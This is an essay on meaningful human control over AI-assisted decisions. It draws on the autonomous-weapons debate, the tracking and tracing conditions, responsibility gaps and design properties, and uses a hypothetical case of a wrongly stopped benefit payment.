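# Meaningful Human Control over AI Decisions: What It Means and How It Could Be Governed

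## What the question is and the words it needs

Meaningful human control is control good enough that a system's behaviour responds to human reasons and people can fairly take responsibility for what it does. The phrase comes from arguments about autonomous weapons in the early 2010s. Lawyers, philosophers and engineers now use it about AI systems in general, and they disagree about what it requires. The disagreement matters most for AI-assisted decisions, which an AI system recommends, shapes or makes while a person or institution stays formally answerable for them.

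In an imaginary benefits office, an AI system compares what claimants have declared with payroll and bank records, and recommends stopping payments where the two disagree. An official sees each recommendation on a screen, with a score and a line of explanation, and signs it. The office then stops the payments and sends the claimant a letter. One claimant is a cleaner whose employer paid two months' wages in one calendar month because of a public holiday. Her income has not changed, but in the records it has doubled, which puts her over the limit. The official signs the recommendation to stop her payments along with the rest of the afternoon's cases.

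The official's part in this might have been more than a signature if the official had had more time, seen the payslips, or been allowed to phone her. Perhaps the official needed to know that the system makes mistakes when payday comes early. Or perhaps the problem began earlier, with whoever decided that a mismatch in the records is enough reason to stop someone's rent money.

### In, on and out of the loop

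People who design and regulate automated systems usually describe the human's role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, set out the terms for robotic weapons. A weapon with a human in the loop fires only on a person's command. A weapon with a human on the loop can select a target and fire by itself, while an operator watches and can override it. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects a target and fires without any human input.

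The official in the benefits office is in the loop because payments can't stop without the official's signature. If the official were on the loop, payments would stop automatically at midnight unless someone objected. If the official were out of the loop, the claimant would learn of the decision before anyone in the office did. Some writers add a human "in command", who has authority over the system's purpose and may never see an individual case.

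These labels describe a person's place in the decision process, but very little of what that person can do there. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, comes close to that line. According to the robotic-warfare expert Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch cites, the operator has half a second to override it. An official who has until midnight to veto any of four hundred stops is not much better off.

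Real agencies are also harder to classify than the three terms suggest. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for review in Universal Credit, a state benefit, and says that staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). A month earlier, an MP had asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation. The department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Both statements can be true, because a model can choose whose claims are reviewed while people decide everything that follows. Whether those people are in the loop depends on whether that choice counts as part of the decision, as it surely does for a claimant who dreads the review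 itself.

New Zealand went further in May 2026, when its Parliament passed a law under which the Ministry of Social Development can approve an automated system to "make any decision" under specified provisions, with appropriate safeguards. The Otago Daily Times' *Using AI for benefit decisions a 'no-brainer'* (2026) reported that officials defended such tools before a parliamentary committee as a "no-brainer", and that the ministry said generative AI like ChatGPT would play no part. But excluding generative AI does not ensure human control, because a fixed rule that compares two numbers can also decide without a person, and would have stopped the cleaner's money just as surely.

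### What a signature leaves out

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered what they call the first full philosophical account of the idea. They began with presence, causal influence and legal liability, which people easily mistake for control.

Presence is the weakest of these. A person can be in the loop and influence some parts of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. Or the person may lack the information and options to use the position effectively. The official can withhold a signature but cannot change the rule that treats two paydays in one month as a doubled income, and may not know that the rule exists, because the screen shows only a high score and the words "undeclared earnings".

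The official signs on purpose, and the signature makes a difference, since without it the money would keep flowing. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that even a substantial, intentional contribution to an outcome may fall short of control, because the person may be unable to respond appropriately under the circumstances or to understand what the system can really do. Late in the day, with a target to meet, an official who believes that the system allows for early paydays will sign the cleaner's case for reasons unrelated to the cleaner, and would have signed it whatever her payslips showed.

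An agency can also decree that whoever signs must answer for the result. The law sometimes allows this, because some forms of liability, such as strict liability, require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that a state that blames someone who lacked these treats that person unfairly and may have trouble securing a conviction. The decree also doesn't give the official any more time or documents. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from law, psychology, computer science and other fields, describes this as the most serious failure of human review, because people are made responsible for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, and everyone else gets an illusion of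 control.

Liability is still useful, even though it does not mean the official could have known better. If the agency must repay the cleaner whatever the cause of the mistake, she gets her rent money and the agency has a reason to fix the rule.

Suppose she loses her flat before anybody notices. Who is to blame? The official saw a score and two words. The developers built what the contract described, the manager bought a system that had passed its tests, and the minister had asked for fewer overpayments. If none of them had enough control or knowledge for blame to be fair, the case is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Human Rights Watch asked a similar question about a weapon that commits an unlawful killing. Its report concluded that blaming the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that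 nobody can punish the robot.

The idea covers only cases where nobody is at fault. If the manager had read a complaint about early paydays and filed it away, somebody would be at fault and there would be no gap, though it may take an inquiry to find that out. Complicated systems produce many cases like that, and to the claimant they look much like real gaps.

### How the phrase arose

The phrase "meaningful human control" grew out of a similar worry about soldiers. In March 2013 a British minister assured Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law and policy, compared that pledge with a 2011 Ministry of Defence document. The ministry had written that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports its targets to one that fires based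 on data from its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal.

A promise of human control alone ruled out very little, because somebody always sets some parameters for a mission. Article 36 thought this was clearly not enough. It asked for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements. The people planning the attack must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows. The official in the benefits office performs the action and will probably get the blame, but has hardly any of the required information.

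Three years later Article 36 (2016) reduced the case to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise substantive control. Article 36 used "meaningful" to name the threshold of control, which lies somewhere above that second case. Critics called the word vague. The organisation answered that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until somebody spelled out the control required, and that the word's main function was to show that this still had to be done. That answer is fair, but it also means that a promise of meaningful control means little until the required control is spelled out.

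Article 36 coined the phrase, as UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, confirms. Later writers sometimes credit it to the Delft philosophers, whose article came five years after *Killer Robots*. The institute saw an advantage in the phrase over talk of loops, because it draws attention to the quality of the control and implies that humans are responsible for each attack. It also noticed that people had begun to drop the end of Article 36's wording, which called for control "over individual attacks". In the diplomatic talks that followed and elsewhere, others spoke of control over weapon systems or their critical functions, and some held that reliable design could supply the control without anyone approving each strike. The same ambiguity arises in the benefits office, where one can want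 control over each stopped payment or over the system that stops them. An agency might well have one without the other.

The idea moved from weapons to civilian machines. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended it to self-driving cars and set two conditions. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts. Tracing requires that the system's results lead back to at least one person who understands the system and is in a position to answer for it. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) also discuss meaningful human control in medical diagnosis and the courts, and find that it still has no universally accepted definition. Others have raised it in connection with software that screens job applicants and with public administration, where a border official may be unable to tell a traveller why an algorithm flagged them.

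### Three views of what the humans are for

People can agree that control should be meaningful and still disagree about what the humans are there to do. A governance frame is a view of what purpose humans serve in a system of AI decisions, and so which powers and institutions they need. Three such frames lead to quite different questions about the benefits office.

Anyone who sees the official as a safeguard will want to know whether somebody checked this output. This is the concern of human oversight, in which assigned people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. The term is established in law, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to assign people to the role and train them, and that success is measured by whether harms become rarer and less severe. In the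 cleaner's case, oversight would mean opening the payslips, spotting the second payday and rejecting the recommendation. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reads the research as showing that people cannot be relied on to do this.

If the system is instead right, and a claimant with two children did earn slightly too much in one month, a checker finds nothing to correct. Somebody still has to judge whether that is a reason to stop the family's money in the middle of December, or to send a reminder and recover the sum slowly. The question here is who weighed the reasons. In the frame of deliberative authority, people weigh them and make the decision, with AI at most as an adviser. They may do this alone, as an official does with a case file, or together, as when a legislature or a panel of citizens settles what should count as a reason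 for stopping a payment.

The remaining question is whether society can still change what the system is for. In the civilisational orientation frame, humans can still choose, question and change the long-run direction of society, whoever makes the individual decisions. In twenty years, the office might make almost no errors and have no staff who have ever assessed a claim by hand. A new government could then want the system to look for people who claim too little instead of too much. If nobody in the ministry understands the system well enough to make that change, or if the only advice comes from other systems built around the old purpose, people have lost control of something important, even though no cleaner has lost money. A milder form of this worry is already present in politics. PSA's *Government Cuts* (2026), a press release from New Zealand's public service union, quotes a think tank's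 warning about a formerly democratic government shaped in substance by "algorithmic systems that humans supervise".

Unlike "human oversight", the terms "deliberative authority" and "civilisational orientation" have no settled legal meaning. They are labels for groups of proposals, and the people who make those proposals may not use these terms or agree with one another.

An office can do well by one frame and badly by another. Careful checkers might catch every double payday for years while applying a rule that no public body ever debated. New Zealand's law is closer to the reverse, because an elected Parliament chose to let software decide and can presumably choose otherwise later, while an official might never check or weigh an individual claim. The PSA complains that the government rushed the bill through under urgency, which would have left legislators little time to weigh the reasons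 for it.

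## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

The official in the benefits office would have signed the cleaner's case whatever her payslips showed. This seems to be the flaw in the signature, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account of meaningful human control around failures of this kind. They took its main parts from an older philosophical debate about when a person controls an action in the sense that makes blame fair. One influential answer is the theory of guidance control, which John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998.

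The theory belongs to compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if all those actions have ordinary causes. Some rival theories tie responsibility to a special human power to escape such causes, which may mean that no one is responsible for a decision that passes through a machine. For compatibilists, responsibility depends on how the process behind an action works, and a machine could be part of that process.

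### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza call the process behind an action its mechanism. Their first condition is that the mechanism be moderately responsive to reasons. This means that the person would recognise strong reasons to do something else in many circumstances, and act on them in at least some. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees somebody in the street who needs help, accepts that he ought to go out, and stays indoors. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but a stronger reason would not have changed it, so it would be unfair to blame him. A man who stays in to finish a film does not have this excuse, because he would have gone out if the need had seemed more urgent.

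The second condition is that the mechanism be the person's own. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it. This means seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may praise or resent them for those decisions, and believing both on decent evidence. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for the toss and can't use it as an excuse. A brainwashed person fails this condition even if they respond flexibly to reasons, because the reasons are someone else's.

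Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the mechanism to include the machine. A commander, a weapon and the screen between them are all part of the process that leads to an attack, much as an official, a scoring model and a rulebook are part of the process that leads to a stopped payment. Responsiveness to reasons then becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. Meaningful human control requires both.

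### Tracking

Tracking requires a decision-making system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software stand between a person and the final effect. The test for this comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A viewer watches Federer about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final, fetches a coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off, sure that Federer has won. Federer has indeed won, but it had started to rain and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. The viewer's belief is true, and reasonable too, but it would have been the same if Federer had lost. For Nozick this means that the viewer did not know. Applied to a system, the test has two parts:

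- If the relevant reason or fact were present, the system would act on it.
- If it were absent, the system would act differently.

Both have to hold across a wide variety of circumstances, including ones that never came up in testing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf, and its record of correct answers could not reveal this flaw. A system can pass the test without being perfect, even if it works with probabilities, but somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

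The benefits software resembles the classifier. The reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant earned more than the limit. If the cleaner's income had really doubled, the software would have recommended a stop, so it passes the first part. But it recommended a stop even though her income had not doubled, because it was tracking the dates of paydays.

Because the condition applies to the whole system, the office could fix this in several ways. The developers could change the rule. The office could instead give the official the payslips and time to read them, so that the software and the official together would track the right fact, even though the software alone does not. Changing the system's surroundings could also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if it has its own lane. Similarly,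 the office could ask employers to report which month each payment covers, to prevent the misleading case.

In an example they borrow from the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, a person's whole task is to press a button by reflex when a light goes on. Nothing happens without the press, but the person only passes the signal along and would press just the same if the light came on for a school instead of a tank. If the light responds to the right facts because other people designed it well, the system as a whole might still track human reasons, but those people would then have the control.

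The definition requires only that the reasons be human. They can be those of an operator, a designer or a legislature, and they can be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control and the commander as plainly culpable. A minister who knowingly kept a faulty system to cut welfare spending would be in control in the same way. Control makes it possible to hold someone responsible for a decision, whether or not the decision is good.

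### Tracing

Responsibility theorists use the word "tracing" for cases like that of the drunk driver. At the moment of the crash the driver may be too incapacitated to control anything, but the responsibility traces back to an earlier choice to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to cases with several people and a machine. Their condition is that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system

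- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have, and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their own role.

One person has to meet both requirements, and an organisation can easily fail to ensure this even when its staff have all the necessary knowledge between them. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that using it responsibly is up to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility, but poor training has led them to overestimate the weapon. In the benefits office, the developers may know that early paydays cause false matches but assume that officials catch them, while the officials know they must answer for each stop but assume that the software allows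 for early paydays.

Tracing can lead to someone who did not understand a problem but was "in a position to understand" it, such as a manager who never opened the complaint about early paydays. The condition also applies before anything goes wrong. It is meant to ensure that somebody along the chain is able and motivated to prevent the harm, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want designers to make it reasonably easy for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

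### Near and distant reasons

A partly automated car can slow, merge and give way whenever the driver has a reason for it to do so, and still not follow the driver's broader plans. To explain this, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio placed reasons on a "proximity scale", as Veluwenkamp (2022) recounts. Proximal reasons are fairly simple and close to the action in time, while distal reasons are the broader plans, values and norms behind them. A car's turn to the right, for example, might be explained by the driver's intention to leave the motorway, the plan to go home, or the wish to be rested for work tomorrow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that may respond impeccably to each reason to brake or yield, but not to the driver's plan to arrive home safely rather than quickly.

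To apply the counterfactual test, suppose the driver stops caring about speed and wants only to arrive safely. If the car would still drive the same way, it does not track that plan. In a fatal crash in 2016, a car in autonomous mode misidentified a large white truck as sky. The driver still had control in the narrow sense, since touching the brake would presumably have slowed the car. But the plan to arrive safely could affect the car only if the driver noticed the truck and acted. This means, oddly, that more automation can sometimes give humans more control, for instance if the car slows down by itself once the driver stops paying attention.

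Near and distant reasons can also belong to different people. The driver's reasons are close to the action, while legislators and society at large contribute distant ones, such as traffic law and ideas about acceptable risk. In the benefits office, the near reason is that this claimant is over the limit this month, and the distant reason is the limit's purpose, which is to support only people who need it. Software could apply the limit without error and still serve that purpose badly. The tracking condition does not specify which reasons prevail when near and distant ones conflict, so somebody has to decide.

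This account also assumes that the reasons exist before the system responds to them. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), a paper on authorship with generative AI, points out that in creative work they often don't. A writer who drafts with a chatbot finds out what the piece is about along the way, so fidelity to the first intention is a poor measure of control. The paper instead judges control by whether the person can still evaluate, accept, reject or revise the new reasons that come up, with real effect on the result. The official's reasons might also form along the way, because the official reads "undeclared earnings" before anything else and may begin to suspect the cleaner as a result. The recommendation and the official's reasons would then agree perfectly, but only because the software had supplied the reasons.

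### Whose reasons count

The official's suspicion raises a further difficulty, which Veluwenkamp found in the tracking condition. "Reason" can mean either a motivating reason or a normative reason. A motivating reason is what moves somebody to act, roughly a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because they falsely believe it will rain has a motivating reason to take it but no normative one. This distinction is separate from the proximity scale, because both kinds of reason occur at every distance from the action. Much of the engineering literature on meaningful human control refers to tracking people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons.

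Veluwenkamp argues that this is a mistake, drawing on the idea of guidance control. An addict has plenty of motivating reasons, such as a craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it, and acts on them reliably, but cannot respond to the good reason to stop. Fischer and Ravizza's theory explains why we excuse the addict only if "reasons" means normative reasons, and an account of machines that relies on the theory for its plausibility has to use the word in the same sense. In practice, if the official wrongly thinks the cleaner is hiding income, software that tracked the official's beliefs would stop her money, while software that tracked the facts would keep paying her.

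But normative reasons raise a problem of their own, because some of them may be agent-neutral, meaning they are reasons for everyone. According to classical utilitarianism, all moral reasons are like this, since everyone has a reason to bring about whatever increases happiness. Suppose the software responds properly to the fact that stopping the payment would make an innocent woman lose her flat. That fact is equally a reason for the official, the developer and the minister, so we can't tell which of them is in control from the fact that the software tracks it. Veluwenkamp concludes that if tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible, as some of its proponents say, the account is incompatible with any moral theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

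Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders could reject such theories, but this is a serious drawback because so many people accept one. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to somebody, but they would lose the support of the theory of responsibility. Or they could use tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons, and use tracing to determine who answers for it. Veluwenkamp finds this last option the most plausible.

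Baum and colleagues instead argue that even a reason that ultimately holds for everyone enters a particular arrangement through somebody's role. A duty of confidentiality, for example, binds a researcher as a member of an institution. The system then tracks the reasons of the person in that role. They accept that this limits the account to cases where there is such a person. Public administration seems a good fit because an agency consists largely of defined roles, but the official's role includes both hearing the claimant and meeting the afternoon's target, and the role alone does not determine which of these the software should respond to. It seems safer to leave responsibility to tracing, at least until the roles are written down more carefully than they are in most agencies.

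### Four properties to design for

An engineer cannot tell from any of this what to build. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) tries to offer more practical guidance by turning the two conditions into four properties. All thirteen researchers had posts at Delft, and Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven were among them. The paper uses two examples, an automated car and a hiring system that scores job candidates from their faces, words and tone of voice in recorded interviews.

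The first property is an explicit moral domain of operation. Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated system can drive. The researchers want designers to also specify where a system ought to operate. A hammer, for example, can injure someone but should only be used to hit nails. In hiring, the domain would have to account for the employer's wish to reduce discrimination and the candidates' interest in how they present themselves, which may conflict.

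The second is that the people and the machine have compatible representations of the task and of each other. If the driver believes the car is in control but its software is set to leave control with the driver, nobody is steering. A hiring system may have the same defect, less visibly, if its "teamwork" scores measure something other than what the employer means by the word.

The third is that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority, and their authority should not exceed their ability. A manager who has the final say over hiring but signs off on the system's recommendations without assessing anyone has authority without the ability to use it. So does a driver whose car alerts them only a second before impact.

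The fourth is a two-way link between what the machine does and what people decided. People who make a morally significant choice should know that they are responsible for it, even if a machine carries it out. The researchers imagine a car that detects an accident, pulls over, and reminds its driver of the duty to help the victims. Anyone investigating an outcome should also be able to trace it back to the human decisions that led to it. For the cleaner, this would mean a record of who decided to count two paydays in one month as a doubled income, and why.

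Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think a system that completely lacks any one of these four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four might not be either. Each property comes in degrees, and the paper sets no threshold for how much is enough.

### Why responsibility seems to require control

Why go to this trouble? The usual argument starts from blame:

1. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they had enough control over it.
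2. Some AI decisions leave nobody with that control.
3. So people must design AI systems in a way that preserves it.

The conclusion also requires the premise that harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed should be prevented. Critics have attacked the argument at all three points. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts them into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who accept the gaps without much concern, and those who are worried.

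Few of the critics reject the first premise outright. Some look for ways to do without blame. One is strict liability, under which the agency would repay the cleaner even if nobody was at fault. Veluwenkamp cites a related proposal by Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who treat the drivers of self-driving cars as collectively responsible and use this to justify a compulsory tax or insurance. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* discusses a more personal remedy, in which certain people take responsibility for a harm simply by performing a speech act. Baum and colleagues hold that someone who had the chance to take precautions can owe the victims an answer without being at fault. None of these proposals refutes the premise, because paying, apologising and explaining are different from deserving blame. But they weaken the argument as a whole, because if victims can get money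 and an explanation without anyone having been in control, blame alone is a weak reason to redesign the system. Preventing harm is a better reason, since compensation would not have stopped the letter to the cleaner.

Tigard (2020) denies the second premise in the title of *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, and Veluwenkamp lists several others who take the same position. A sceptic can generalise from the manager who ignored the complaint and argue that following the chain back will usually turn up a fault somewhere. If nobody understood the software, for example, whoever should have arranged the training is to blame. But the fault may be very small compared with the harm, and it hardly seems fair either to blame a training manager for a lost home because of one cancelled workshop.

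The argument can rest on the weaker premise that some AI decisions leave control with the wrong people, or with people nobody can identify. Veluwenkamp distinguishes whether anyone is responsible from whether we can know who is. When many people and several machines contribute to an outcome, someone may be responsible even though no inquiry can identify them. Veluwenkamp also notes that even if responsibility gaps don't exist, it matters that the right person has control. The benefits office fits the weaker premise whether or not it contains a true gap.

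Gogoshin lists Johannes Himmelreich, Michael Robillard and Peter Königs among those who hold that responsibility gaps exist but are unproblematic. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that this position is incoherent, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it is a problem. On this view, Tigard's denial that gaps exist is at least consistent, while Königs's compromise is not. The objection seems too quick, because Königs could drop the word "gap" and speak of harms without a culprit, which people routinely accept in cases such as lightning striking a barn.

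How bad such harms are probably depends on the setting. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that the rules of war require someone who can justly be held responsible for each death, and that weapons which make this impossible are impermissible. If Sparrow is right, a responsibility gap in war is intolerable, and one remedy is not to use the weapon. It is harder to show that every mistaken benefit decision must have someone to blame, if the agency corrects it quickly. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of a control gap, and describe the task as building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. I find this a stronger basis for the conclusion because it does not depend on a theory of blame.

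### A machine that gets the reasons right by itself

If the aim is acceptable risk, though, human control may not be necessary. A future benefits system might stop the right payments for the right reasons with nobody involved. The engineer Mary Cummings makes a practical version of this argument, as Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*. She argues that people make mistakes when they work with automation, and that machines outperform them at various tasks. She would therefore rather certify machines for those tasks than keep humans in control of them.

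Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that a system, however intelligent and responsive, is under meaningful *human* control only if its actions trace back to a person who understands and endorses them. They compare a system that fails this condition to someone acting under brainwashing. Their claim is true, but mostly by definition, and it will not persuade anyone who cares only whether the cleaner gets her money.

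A better reply is that somebody has to find out whether the system responds to the right reasons. The wolf classifier looked flawless until people checked which parts of the images it relied on, and a certifier who makes such checks is a person who understands the system and answers for the verdict. Calvert makes much the same point when he argues that certification belongs under tracing. Another good reply is that people disagree about which reasons are the right ones, such as whether a small overpayment justifies stopping a family's income in December. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that this is a normative question. A machine could apply an answer, but someone must have the standing to give that answer and to change it after an election.

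The objection does show that neither condition requires a person to take part in every decision. A simple, well-understood rule that raises everyone's payment in April could meet both conditions without anyone supervising it. For weapons, however, people still disagree about whether control exercised beforehand is enough.

### Whether anyone can build it

Critics most often complain that meaningful human control is too vague to implement. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, largely agrees. He finds that the idea still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems and that rival interpretations have been diverging. He draws on work on weapons, cars and healthcare to produce nine principles and a general map of who can influence a system, from its user to regulators and society. Tracing fits the map well because one can list the people involved and ask what each knows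 and can do. Earlier work on automated driving has turned the answers into a score. Calvert concedes that tracking is harder to capture, because someone has to define the relevant reasons and validate them again for each system.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure control directly. In a virtual-reality simulator, 24 drivers overtook traffic on a two-lane road at a fixed 50 kilometres an hour. In every automated run, the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist and would have hit the rider unless the driver intervened. In one mode, the driver and the automation both pushed on the steering wheel continuously. In the other, a firm enough push by the driver switched the automation off for a while. After each run, the drivers rated, from 1 to 10, statements about whether they had enough control, whether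 the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. These statements represented three of the four Delft properties; the researchers left out the fourth, the moral domain, because it was the same in both modes.

As the researchers had predicted, the more the driver's steering conflicted with the car's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also reacted faster to the failure when they shared the steering throughout. But contrary to the prediction, slower reactions went with higher ratings for control. The study had only 24 young volunteers from around one university, and the researchers present it as a trial of the method, not as a finding about drivers in general. Even so, the unexpected result is a reason for caution about certifying human control by asking people whether they feel in control.

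The counterfactual test is easier to run on software like that in the benefits office than in a car. A tester could move the second payday in the cleaner's file one day later, into the next month, leave her earnings as they are, and check that the recommendation stays the same, as it should. The tester could then double her real earnings and check that the recommendation changes. A few hundred pairs of files like these would show fairly precisely what the software tracks, once somebody has written down which differences should matter.

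## Whether control must be exercised at the moment of action

A commander who wants to destroy the tanks in a stretch of countryside might launch a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until its sensors detect something that matches its target description, then dives onto it. The commander chooses the area, the hours and the description, but nobody chooses the particular vehicle it hits or watches the strike. Some writers hold that people control such a strike only if someone decides on it close to the time it happens. Others think that planning, the decision to launch, and limits on area, time and target can be enough.

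The benefits office can at least repay the cleaner, but no one can undo a mistaken strike. Control exercised in advance is therefore harder to justify for weapons.

### The case for a decision near the time

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued for a human decision in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). In outline:

1. A killing in war is justified only if someone has judged that this target may be attacked and that the harm to bystanders would not be excessive.
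2. Judging this means applying general rules to a particular situation, and it takes a human being to do that.
3. So people may not hand the decision to kill to an automated process.

Asaro compares this with due process in court, where the law expects a person to weigh the case. The second premise can mean either that machines are not good enough at the task or that a killing requires a person's judgement however good the machine is. Better machines would refute the premise only in the first sense.

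Neither reading settles when the person must decide. *Banning Autonomous Killing* (2014), by the international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, refers in its subtitle to a requirement that humans make "near-time lethal decisions". This requirement rests on an additional premise, that the facts can change between launch and strike. A tank crew may surrender, or a farmer may drive into the field. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those in charge to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, which can hardly become apparent if nobody is watching.

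### The case for control before launch

Mark Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) starts from the way armed forces plan. Before anyone fires, staff have set objectives, investigated possible targets, matched weapons to them and estimated the harm to civilians. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The law of war places its duties on the people who plan and decide on an attack.
2. They can carry out those duties before launch if they know how the weapon behaves and what it is likely to meet.
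3. So a weapon that finds its own targets within the limits of their plan can be under human control, and nobody has to decide a second time.

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled Systems*, extends this argument to defend weapons that nobody can guide or stop after launch. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood holds that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

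People can do a good deal to control a weapon before it acts. They can limit its hardware, for example by giving it a single grenade, which can't bring down a tower block, or a range of five miles, which keeps it from reaching a city fifty miles away. They can also make it switch itself off after an hour, decide which sensors must agree before it strikes, and load a list of markings it must never attack. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It reliably tells tanks from cars but confuses tanks with bulldozers and heavy farm machines. A competent commander would therefore keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when farm machines are idle but tanks are still deployed. Together, such limits narrow what the weapon might do to something close to what the commander wants.

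Wood also argues by analogy. If control had to be direct, there would be something inherently wrong with laying anti-tank mines, launching self-guided missiles, or firing long-range artillery, and Wood thinks there clearly isn't. But anti-tank mines are an example that favors Wood's argument. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, largely because soldiers and children alike can set them off and they can stay active for years. The analogy supports prior control when the limits are tight and someone can foresee what will set the weapon off.

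Wood is not quite consistent about how much foresight meaningful control requires. Wood writes that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air has meaningful control of the weapon and is merely using it with gross negligence. But Wood also holds that a machine is under meaningful control only if its user can reasonably foresee what it will do, and the person firing into the air has no idea where the bullets will land. The stricter requirement is better, because under the looser one almost any launch would count as controlled. Even the stricter one assumes, as Wood openly states, that commanders act in good faith and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field.

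### A few seconds to react

A missile-defence system on a ship may have only seconds to identify an incoming missile and fire. Nobody can weigh distinction and proportionality in that time, so a person required to approve each shot would either press the button by reflex or act too late to save the ship. Wood calls the demand for direct control over individual attacks a disguised ban, because it would forbid defensive systems that armed forces have used for decades.

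In automated missile defence, the human decisions that matter most come before the moment of action. Officers decide when to switch the system on, which part of the sky it covers, and what speed and path identify an object as a missile. The main danger is that the system will fire on a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. An operator with three seconds to decide is unlikely to spot the mistake, but a rule keeping aircraft out of the area the system covers would prevent it.

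Those who require a human decision near the moment of action could exempt weapons that shoot at missiles, but they would need a reason. The obvious reason is that a missile has nobody in it, which concerns who may die and has little to do with when the decision is made.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an "attack". Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack, and Wood points out that in the law of war an attack can be a larger concerted effort than a single strike. On that reading, switching on the ship's defences for the night could be one decision about one attack. But the same reading could also allow someone to describe a weapon's week-long search for targets as one attack.

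### Hours over a wide area

The loitering munition shows the limits of exercising control in advance. In an invented example, a bulldozer or harvester crosses its search area at random, once every twenty hours on average. The chance of at least one crossing within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/20), which is about 1 per cent for a fifteen-minute flight and about 26 per cent for a six-hour flight. If the area is four times as large and such vehicles cross each part of it just as often, the six-hour figure is about 70 per cent. The weapon and the commander's knowledge of it are the same in each case, but a launch decision that was careful for the fifteen-minute flight would be reckless for the six-hour one.

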